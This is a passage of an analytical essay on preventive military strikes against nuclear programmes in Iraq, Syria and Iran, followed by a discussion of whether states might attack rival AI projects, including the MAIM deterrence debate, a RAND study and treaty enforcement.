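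Attackers also choose their targets, which can bias the results in either direction. A government that bombs only what it is sure of destroying will have a higher success rate than it would against the programmes it left alone. But governments also tend to attack the most determined opponents, who are the most likely to rebuild. A comparison would need similar programmes that nobody bombed, and there are hardly any. The details of each case are therefore a better guide to delay than an average.

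### What a lasting effect seems to require

Israel's strike on al-Kibar destroyed the one building that Syria's programme could not do without. A programme with several routes to a bomb can lose any one facility and continue. The attacker also has to find the target early enough, and Israel had only months to find and bomb al-Kibar before the reactor might have started.

Bombing is more likely to stop a programme that depends on foreign suppliers, because other governments can cut off supply after a raid. Nobody would sell Iraq another reactor like Osirak, and North Korea could not easily help Syria again. A programme built on domestic expertise is harder to stop. Bombs do not destroy what scientists know, so Iraq's engineers could still build electromagnetic separators themselves.

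The attacker also has to know where all the programme's facilities are and be able to prevent rebuilding, either by bombing again or by sending inspectors. Israel promised in 1981 to attack any new Iraqi programme, but Iraq hid the next one well enough that nobody abroad understood its size, and Israel lacked the intelligence to act on its promise.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, including al-Kibar, which is partly why al-Kibar fits them well. The 1991 Gulf War is a fairer test, since the US-led coalition was much stronger than Israel and the target was much larger than a single reactor.

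### What the bombs missed in Iraq in 1991

The American-led coalition bombed Iraq for about six weeks from 17 January 1991. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force after the war found that planners had started with two nuclear targets and knew of eight by the end. Inspectors later identified more than 20 sites connected with the weapons programme.

Coalition aircraft hit Tarmiya without knowing that it was an enrichment plant. They did not bomb the centrifuge centre at Rashidiya, and Al-Atheer, where Iraq planned to design and assemble its bomb, survived almost intact. The highly enriched reactor fuel also survived, and Iraq moved part of it to pits on farmland near Tuwaitha.

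After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA and a new UN commission destroy or remove what they found. Iraq tried to hide its enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September inspectors found documents in Baghdad that described the bomb project, and Iraqi troops held them in a car park for four days to try to get the papers back. In 1992 the inspectors had al-Atheer's main buildings blown up, and by February 1994 they had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium from the country.

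Even inspectors with these powers missed things. Iraq did not admit Rashidiya's role until 1995, after Hussein Kamal fled to Jordan. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq again, but the Iraq Survey Group found after 2003 that Saddam had not restarted the programme.

In 1991, the largest air campaign since Vietnam damaged Iraq's nuclear programme without ending it. Inspections then ended it, but only because Iraq had lost a war and faced sanctions until it complied. Israel could not impose similar conditions on Iraq in 1981 or on Syria in 2007. Syria's case closed after a change of government, when the new rulers wanted the inspectors to come.

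### Iran before the attacks

Iran met almost none of the conditions. The annex to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities at eight sites. The main enrichment halls at Natanz were underground, the plant at Fordow was inside a mountain, and Iran stored enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. Its engineers had worked on centrifuges for more than 30 years and could build their own.

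Outsiders knew a great deal about Iran's declared nuclear plants, which inspectors visited often, but less about the industry that supplied them. Iran had kept the IAEA out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so by 2025 the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

The IAEA estimated that Iran held 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. No other state without nuclear weapons had ever produced uranium enriched to that level under the NPT. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of U-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms of U-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Murphy reports that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

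Once Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent, little of the enrichment work for a bomb remained. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 190 units from natural uranium, but only a little over two from 60 percent material if the plant leaves behind waste at 20 percent. Enough for a first bomb would take about 60 units. If each of Iran's better centrifuges does about five units a year, a single cascade of 174 centrifuges could finish in about four weeks. Iran would also have had to turn the uranium into metal and build the weapon.

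### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for 13 June. Israel attacked that morning, and the inspectors cancelled the visit.

Israel bombed nuclear sites until 24 June and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American bombers dropped 14 bombs of 13.6 tonnes each on the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, because Israel had no weapon that could reach Fordow's halls.

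The IAEA judged that the attacks had affected seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material: Fordow, two enrichment plants at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel and related materials. The attacks also hit the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab, while thirteen declared facilities were unaffected.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the June 2025 strikes on Iran knocked out almost 22,000 centrifuges and left the plants that housed them with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, adds that satellite images show the strikes also destroyed plants that prepared uranium for enrichment and made uranium metal, and damaged a centrifuge factory.

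Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's programme varied more than estimates of the damage. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Both estimates were defensible because the delay depended on whether Iran could still reach its 60 percent enriched uranium. Rebuilding an industry to enrich natural uranium would take years, but enriching the 60 percent material to weapons grade in a small hidden plant would take less time.

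### The end of most inspections

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for returning to the other sites.

The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 28 September, six Security Council resolutions came back into force, requiring Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. Iran considers their return legally void. On 20 November, the IAEA's board asked Grossi to report on the missing uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated.

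Iran still allowed some visits to undamaged sites, the last to a waste store at Karaj on 15 February 2026, but refused access to any site that had been bombed. In a letter of 2 February it told the IAEA that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi replied that the safeguards agreement did not permit such a condition.

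Iran's argument has some practical merit, since an inventory of surviving material would also help anyone planning another attack. But refusing inspections hides whatever Iran may be doing with the material, and the agency cannot tell which reason matters more to Iran.

In early February the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It asked to inspect them, and Iran replied that both the tunnels and the fourth enrichment plant had been attacked. Iran did not say where the plant was.

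### The war that began on 28 February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi present as a technical adviser. They planned technical meetings in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

Nuclear sites were a smaller part of this campaign than of the first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, which the agency saw in satellite images on 3 March. It also lists further attacks on the site that month. An attack on 27 March severely damaged the heavy-water production plant at Khondab. Iran also reported four attacks on the site of the Bushehr power station, and images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. The reactor was loaded with fuel, so a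 direct hit could have caused the kind of contamination that Israel had tried to avoid in 1981 and 2007.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds two industrial targets, a yellowcake plant at Ardakan and the centrifuge factory at Karaj, which Israel had already bombed in 2025. It also says that the attackers hit sites connected with weapons work in both campaigns, and criticises the IAEA for not discussing those sites.

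The attackers returned to entrances, factories and raw materials, which suggests that they were trying to prevent the programme from being rebuilt. There is no public sign that they destroyed or captured the enriched uranium.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Iran is still a member of the NPT and still says its programme is peaceful. Since the war began, inspectors have seen only Bushehr, which they visited in June 2026 and again in the autumn. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the three enrichment plants known to have been working in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged, and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

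The International Atomic Energy Agency believes that Iran kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the Isfahan tunnels before the attacks, but does not know how much is there now. The Institute for Science and International Security says some of it may also be buried at Fordow, in a tunnel near Natanz that dates from 2007, or in a newer complex called Pickaxe Mountain.

Iran's fourth enrichment plant is as much of a mystery as it was in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

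Western governments have responded with resolutions. In September, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced a draft resolution in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) to complete the formal step that the IAEA's statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. Iran's ambassador, Najafi, aligned his country with a joint statement delivered by Russia in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Grossi has tried a softer approach. In November he encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 19 November the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

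| Condition | Osirak, 1981 | al-Kibar, 2007 | Iraq, 1991 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target the programme could not do without | Yes, for plutonium | Yes | No | No |
| Dependence on foreign supply | High for the reactor, lower for enrichment | High | Partial | Low |
| Weak domestic expertise | Partly | Probably | No | No |
| Knowledge of the important sites | Good at the time, poor later | Good on the reactor, poor on the fuel | Poor | Good on the old plants, poor on the uranium and the fourth plant |
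| Action afterwards | Threats, but no further Israeli strike | Warnings and one day of inspection at the site | Inspections, sanctions and later strikes | A second campaign, almost no inspections |
| Result | Secret enrichment programme | No known rebuilding | Programme dismantled | Unsettled |

### A lasting setback or a stronger motive

The argument that the setback will last starts with what Iran lost. Iran had spent more than two decades building the plants at Natanz and Fordow. It now has to replace thousands of centrifuges, the factories that made their parts and the plants that turned uranium into gas or metal. It has also lost experienced scientists, and it has to rebuild while Israel and the United States are watching. The attacks of 2026 made the threat of further bombing more believable than Begin's promise was in 1981, because the attackers had returned within nine months. Nobody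 has shown that Iran has resumed enrichment.

That absence of evidence is less reassuring than it was before the war. When inspectors worked at Natanz and Fordow, they would have noticed within weeks if Iran had started making weapons-grade uranium there. Now the International Atomic Energy Agency says it cannot tell whether any enrichment is taking place, and Israel and the United States depend on satellites and spies. These have worked very well in Iran, but they missed 55 tonnes of fuel even when they found the al-Kibar reactor.

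Those who think the attacks strengthened Iran's motive to build a bomb can point to its government's decisions since then to suspend cooperation with nuclear inspectors, end the Cairo agreement and refuse to account for enough uranium for ten bombs. Both campaigns began while Iran was negotiating with the United States, which makes it harder for any Iranian official to argue that concessions bring safety. Work has also continued underground. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild the whole centrifuge programme, from making parts to enriching uranium.

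None of this proves that Iran has decided to build a weapon. A government would hide its uranium if it wanted a bomb, but also if it feared another attack or wanted something to trade in negotiations. Iraq's decision became clear only from documents and witnesses after it lost a war, and there is no comparable evidence for Iran.

The two readings are compatible because one is mainly about capacity and the other about intention. Iran almost certainly has a smaller nuclear industry than it had in June 2025 and more reason to want a deterrent. How long the strikes delay a first bomb depends mostly on whether Iran can recover the 60 percent uranium and run one or two cascades undetected. If it can, the loss of 22,000 centrifuges causes very little delay, since the last step needs fewer than 1 percent of that number. If the uranium is out of reach under collapsed tunnels, or if the attackers would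 see any attempt to dig it out, the delay could last for years.

December 2026, eighteen months after the first attacks on Iran, is also too soon to judge their result. Eighteen months after the Osirak raid, at the end of 1982, the raid would have looked like a complete success. The reactor was in ruins, inspectors were reporting no problems, and Iraq was absorbed in its war with Iran. But Iraq had opened a secret enrichment office less than a year earlier, and its first separator would not work until 1986.

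## Whether AI leaders might use preventive force against rivals

Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons when it bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria, which had none. Researchers have begun to ask whether a government might attack a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) projects for similar reasons. They are mainly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Some think that whoever built superintelligence first could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that even nuclear-armed states could no longer resist.

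Nobody has shown that AI would give a country such a lead. But a government might still attack based on a forecast, as Israel did in 1981, when Begin could not be sure that Iraq would build a bomb. The most important difference from Israel's raids is that the two countries ahead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

### Who would attack whom

In the best-known proposal, the country that is behind would be the one to attack. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They described a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects,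 and because every state would expect this, none would try.

Most writers on MAIM expect any attacker to be China, because American companies are some months ahead. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have even more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. In the Middle East, the equivalent of an attack by the side that is behind would have been an Arab raid on Dimona before Israel had a bomb. Egyptian aircraft flew over the site in May 1967, but no Arab air force bombed it.

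A country in the lead might also attack to stop a rival from overtaking it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the options that officials should study in case China makes a surprise breakthrough. He also wants American agencies to work out in advance what intelligence would justify such a step. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres because of how China might later use them would be "the height of recklessness".

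Stokes was asking officials only to plan for a strike. The same report recommends talks with China about AI and expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power.

The only state with AGI might use force to stop rivals from building it. This case is the closest to Israel's, because the Begin Doctrine protects what is widely presumed to be a regional nuclear monopoly. Such an attack is also harder to justify than one by a weaker state, since the attacker would be protecting an advantage rather than escaping a danger. Its government would almost certainly claim to be doing both, as Israel did.

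Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have announced an AI version of the Begin Doctrine. American officials have talked more about winning the AI race than about using force against rivals. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Donald Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. They do not think China is racing towards superintelligence yet. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

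### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct study of the subject is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Burdette and Demelash identified four variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applied them to three scenarios. They later retitled the study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the variables and some of the findings in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

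Whether leaders would attack depends partly on how much they expect power to shift. They have most reason to attack if they think AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. They have less reason if they expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armies, because a country that fell behind would have time to catch up.

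Leaders also have to judge whether an attack would work. Israel destroyed Iraq's only large reactor in 80 seconds, but an AI industry with spare capacity in many places might recover quickly. The RAND study therefore recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

The decision to attack also depends on the risks, including retaliation and escalation from a limited strike to a general war. These risks were unusually low in 1981 because Iraq was fighting Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel.

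The last factor is whether leaders expect conflict anyway, either as a war or as demands they could not refuse once the rival was stronger. Begin expected it from Saddam, whose country considered itself at war with Israel. The United States and China distrust each other, but they also trade heavily, and neither calls for the other's destruction.

These variables fit into a rough inequality. An attack looks worthwhile to a government if

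*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the rival would gain a decisive advantage and use it, *r* is the share of that danger an attack would remove, *L* is the loss if the danger came true, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking. Suppose that American leaders thought there was a 50 percent chance of Chinese domination, and that bombing would remove a tenth of that danger because China would rebuild. The attack would lower the risk by five percentage points. If the leaders considered nuclear war as bad as domination, they should not attack if doing so carried more than a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. Israel's calculation in 1981 was much easier, because a raid would remove the reactor completely and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

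Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This makes sense because once a country had AGI, its leaders would have direct evidence of what it could do, and perhaps new weapons. Before then, they would be risking war over a technology that might disappoint.

Earlier nuclear monopolies suggest that even a leader with a clear advantage usually holds back. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to remain so. American officials studied attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided not to. Israel is the main exception, and it was a small country facing neighbours it considered mortal enemies.

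### Beliefs about what AI can do

The RAND estimate depends heavily on what leaders believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists the assumptions behind the case for an AI race, including that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive advantage. The paper points out that losing is much less frightening if that assumption is false. The main motive for a preventive attack would then disappear too.

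In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off computer networks, while the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. A nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race might become much poorer and weaker than its rival, but it could still make an invasion suicidal.

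Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected a disarming strike would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. For example, Begin apparently called the decisive meeting in October 1980 after hearing a greatly inflated figure for Iraq's weapons-grade uranium.

According to Clark, advisers who convince government leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may also give those leaders a reason to attack. Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, particularly while the country is ahead and China is nervous. He concedes that the government has little influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

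Rendall and colleagues think the risk of a preventive attack is lower for now because many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war, even if neither side went to war over AI itself.

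Simulations provide a little evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments because its players know that superintelligence is the subject, whereas a real cabinet would first have to be convinced that it was coming. It is more informative about what leaders might do once they were convinced.

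### A reactor and an AI project compared

A project developing the most capable AI systems lacks most of the features that made the Osirak and al-Kibar reactors attractive targets.

| Feature | The two reactors | A frontier AI project | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Iraq declared Osirak; photographs identified al-Kibar | Large data centres are easy to see, but the abilities of the AI inside them are not | Partly |
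| Single point of failure | One building | Many data centres, unless a state concentrates the work | Mostly not |
| Clear deadline | Reactor start-up | No agreed threshold | No |
| Ease of rebuilding | Difficult without foreign suppliers | Easier for a rich state, if it can get advanced chips | Partly |
| Copying or theft | Impossible for a reactor | Easy to copy once someone has access | No |
| Power to retaliate | Conventional forces, with good reasons not to use them | Nuclear weapons, if the target is the United States or China | No |
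| Allies' likely tolerance | Light penalties in 1981, near silence in 2007 | Probably low, because allies could be drawn into a nuclear war | Doubtful |

#### Seeing the project

Syria could make a reactor look like a plain box, but a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. However, photographs of the computers inside do not show how capable the AI is, whereas analysts could recognise al-Kibar by matching its parts to those of the reactor at Yongbyon. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

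Spies could learn more, and Delaney thinks American companies are unlikely to protect their work well enough to stop China from following it. But a government can know what a rival has built without knowing what the rival will be able to do with it. Everyone knew that Osirak was a reactor, for example, but it was hard to tell what Iraq would be able to do with it.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the AI company OpenAI, replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Competitors also have little reason to be open with each other, which weakens Kreps's argument.

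#### Finding something decisive to bomb

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, by contrast, lists the concentration of computing power as a reason to think sabotage could work. Both can be right, because a company may train its best model at a few sites while many others could take over if those were lost. Iraq's nuclear programme was likewise less dependent on a few sites in 1991 than in 1981, and it survived six weeks of bombing.

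*The Manhattan Trap* warns that the strict security needed to protect a superintelligence project would probably concentrate the work in one place, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. A national project of that kind would look much more like Osirak than the present industry does.

Destroyed equipment might also be slow to replace, because few factories make advanced chips. Nobody would sell Iraq a replacement for Osirak, and a country that lost its chips during a crisis over Taiwan could also struggle to replace them. The United States and China have far more money and engineers than Iraq had, so such a loss would probably delay their programmes rather than end them.

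#### Knowing when time has run out

Israel treated reactor start-up as a deadline for an attack because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. A data centre does not become similarly dangerous to bomb once its AI system crosses some level of ability, although the AI might by then be helping to defend it.

Begin and Olmert believed they had to decide by a particular month. Without such a deadline, leaders considering force against a rival's AI program might never agree that the moment had come. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", in which the side that is ahead advances in steps that are each too small to justify a war.

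#### Stealing instead of bombing

A trained AI model is stored as numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Bombing the data centre where a company trained a model does not destroy copies held elsewhere. A country that is behind could also steal a model instead of attacking, an option that Iraq and Syria's enemies never had. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, although a thief would still need enough computing power to use it well.

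Mueller suggests that China's leaders may prefer to let the United States take the lead, then copy its work and put it to better use. A preventive attack would get in the way of this plan. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. For either country, espionage looks much cheaper than bombing and much less likely to start a war.

#### Retaliation and allies

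The analogy fails most seriously when the target has nuclear weapons. Israeli ministers argued for months about the size of the 2007 raid because they feared 100 Syrian missiles. A nuclear-armed rival could kill millions of people in reply, and an attacker would have to take that possibility seriously even if retaliation was unlikely. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position in 1969, when it hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

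Israel's allies also had little to lose by tolerating its raids. Iraq and Syria had few friends, and neither could draw the United States into a war it might lose. Japan, South Korea and the European allies would have much stronger reasons to object to an American attack on Chinese data centres, because they could expect to suffer badly if it escalated.

The comparison works better for a country without nuclear weapons that depends on a few large data centres and imported chips. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons. But this was not a preventive strike like the one on Osirak, because Iran attacked during its war with the United States and Israel, and not to stop either Gulf state from building advanced AI.

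### The argument over MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They write that states would threaten to sabotage "preemptively" any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. By the usual definitions, such sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive, because the rival would be about to gain a capability, not to attack. Israel's ambassador used the same reasoning in 1981, when he treated the start-up of Osirak as the emergency.

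MAIM is also meant to discourage a state from building something, whereas mutual assured destruction discourages it from firing weapons it is allowed to own. The state that enforces MAIM has to use force first. Both features make MAIM more like the Begin Doctrine than the nuclear balance it is named after. Wildeford and Delaney observe in a note that for countries the NPT does not recognise as nuclear powers, building a bomb is itself the red line.

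#### What the critics say

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would very probably survive and get through. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these: the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They consider the other three uncertain, because sabotage might fail, the victim's ability to strike back is unclear and people might lose control of the AI.

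They also doubt that a threat to attack AI projects would be believed, since the target could threaten something worse. They note that the first Trump administration declared in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that starting a nuclear war was more frightening than possible domination by American AI.

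*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had already questioned the proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates its main objections: there are too many targets for the threat to be credible, intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

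Threatening to retaliate in kind would not be enough to deter an attack. Mueller compares the situation to chess, where a losing player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A country far behind in AI could accept losing its own data centres if the leader lost more. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten targets other than AI, which brings back the danger of escalation.

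#### How defenders reply

In comments below Wildeford and Delaney's article, supporters of MAIM propose drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. They call this an "intelligence recursion" because each generation of AI would build the next. They expect it to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could settle the details through official and unofficial talks.

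This is clearer than a general ban on dangerous AI, but still hard to apply. Rendall and colleagues argue that early stages of such a process may already be visible, given how much AI engineering AI agents now do. A rival would have to decide how much human involvement is too little, and the companies keep the information it would need secret. No state is known to have attacked over the progress so far, and each year without a response makes further progress look more normal.

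The defenders also argue that the danger to a state depends on how far ahead a rival is, rather than on the general level of AI, which the critics focus on. If the gap stays small, nobody needs to attack, and stealing a model can count as sabotage because it narrows the gap. With this argument the defenders answer the objection that superintelligence need not bring world domination, but they also concede that MAIM might often amount to ordinary espionage.

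Delaney also argues on the defenders' behalf that an unclear red line can still deter, just as Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft. Delaney adds that a government could start with mild measures and escalate, which would show the target where the line was and leave time to negotiate.

Israel's experience with Iraq makes the second reply less convincing. The bombs at La Seyne-sur-Mer and the killing of al-Meshad were milder than an air raid, but nobody admitted to them, and Iraq continued its nuclear program. Secret sabotage protects the attacker from retaliation because nobody can be sure who did it, but that uncertainty also makes it a poor way to send a message.

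Finally, the defenders say that governments can strengthen MAIM. They could build data centres far from cities, disclose how much computing power they have, and limit how well they protect it. This would keep every project vulnerable, as nuclear deterrence kept populations vulnerable. Mueller thinks this would be difficult in the United States, where there is a great deal of infrastructure and private companies own most of it. Weak protection would also expose companies to thieves and terrorists, whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep away from advanced AI.

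#### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the previous steps hold.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70 percent |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | About 60 percent |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60 percent |

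Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work roughly as its supporters expect. The estimate would fall to 15 percent if each probability were ten points lower and rise to 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

Delaney's figures also give China a 42 percent chance of successfully sabotaging American AI, and in four out of ten of those cases the United States does not back down. Together they imply a 17 percent chance, which Delaney does not calculate, of a confrontation in which China has done serious damage and the United States refuses to give way. This does not contradict RAND's conclusion that war is unlikely, because such a confrontation need not lead to war. Most of Delaney's cases could involve cyberattacks, which rivals already carry out against each other without going to war.

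These numbers are one researcher's judgments, and the steps affect one another. China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight, and the United States might not race openly if it expected China to attack. Delaney also separates whether MAIM will happen from whether it should. Someone who thinks a hurried superintelligence would probably escape human control may accept some risk of war to slow its development, while someone more afraid of nuclear war will not.

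### Force to enforce a treaty

In all these cases a state would decide alone that a rival had gone too far. In a March 2023 essay for Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, instead called for an international agreement to stop the largest AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

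In the argument that followed, people disputed whether Osirak was a precedent. The raid shows that a state can bomb a facility it considers dangerous without starting a wider war. It is otherwise a poor match, because Israel belonged to no agreement and attacked an NPT member that had accepted inspections. Yudkowsky wanted the members of an agreement to act together against a country that had refused to join. The raid also pushed Iraq towards a secret programme, which would be a bad result for anyone who wanted a worldwide halt.

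An agreement would remove some of the objections that governments raised against Israel. Members could settle in advance what was forbidden, who would inspect and what would happen to a violator. The same rules would bind the enforcers, so critics could not accuse them of protecting a monopoly. A government accused of cheating would have a chance to answer before anyone used force.

A treaty does not normally bind a country that has not joined it, and the UN Charter does not give states the right to bomb an outsider just because they have signed an agreement among themselves. For that they would need authorisation from the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The Council could therefore authorise force against a small country that built a forbidden data centre, but not against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.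 Even if both joined the treaty, it would still depend on their willingness to stay in it.

Checking compliance would also be harder than under the NPT. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are almost identical and run through the whole economy, so inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also see commercial and military secrets. The IAEA can weigh plutonium and compare the total with 8 kilograms, but inspectors who counted AI chips could not tell from the number what an AI system can do.

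Vaynman and Volpe suggest a smaller arrangement, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. The cartel could make each side's weapons easier to judge, but it would not limit how capable AI became, so it would not satisfy someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears.

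Even perfect inspections would not settle how to penalise a nuclear-armed violator. A treaty could make an attack on its data centres more legitimate, but the violator could retaliate as destructively as it could without one. Sanctions and the suspension of chip supplies would be safer penalties, and a treaty would make it easier for many countries to apply them together.

### Restraint and the "Rideout" strategy

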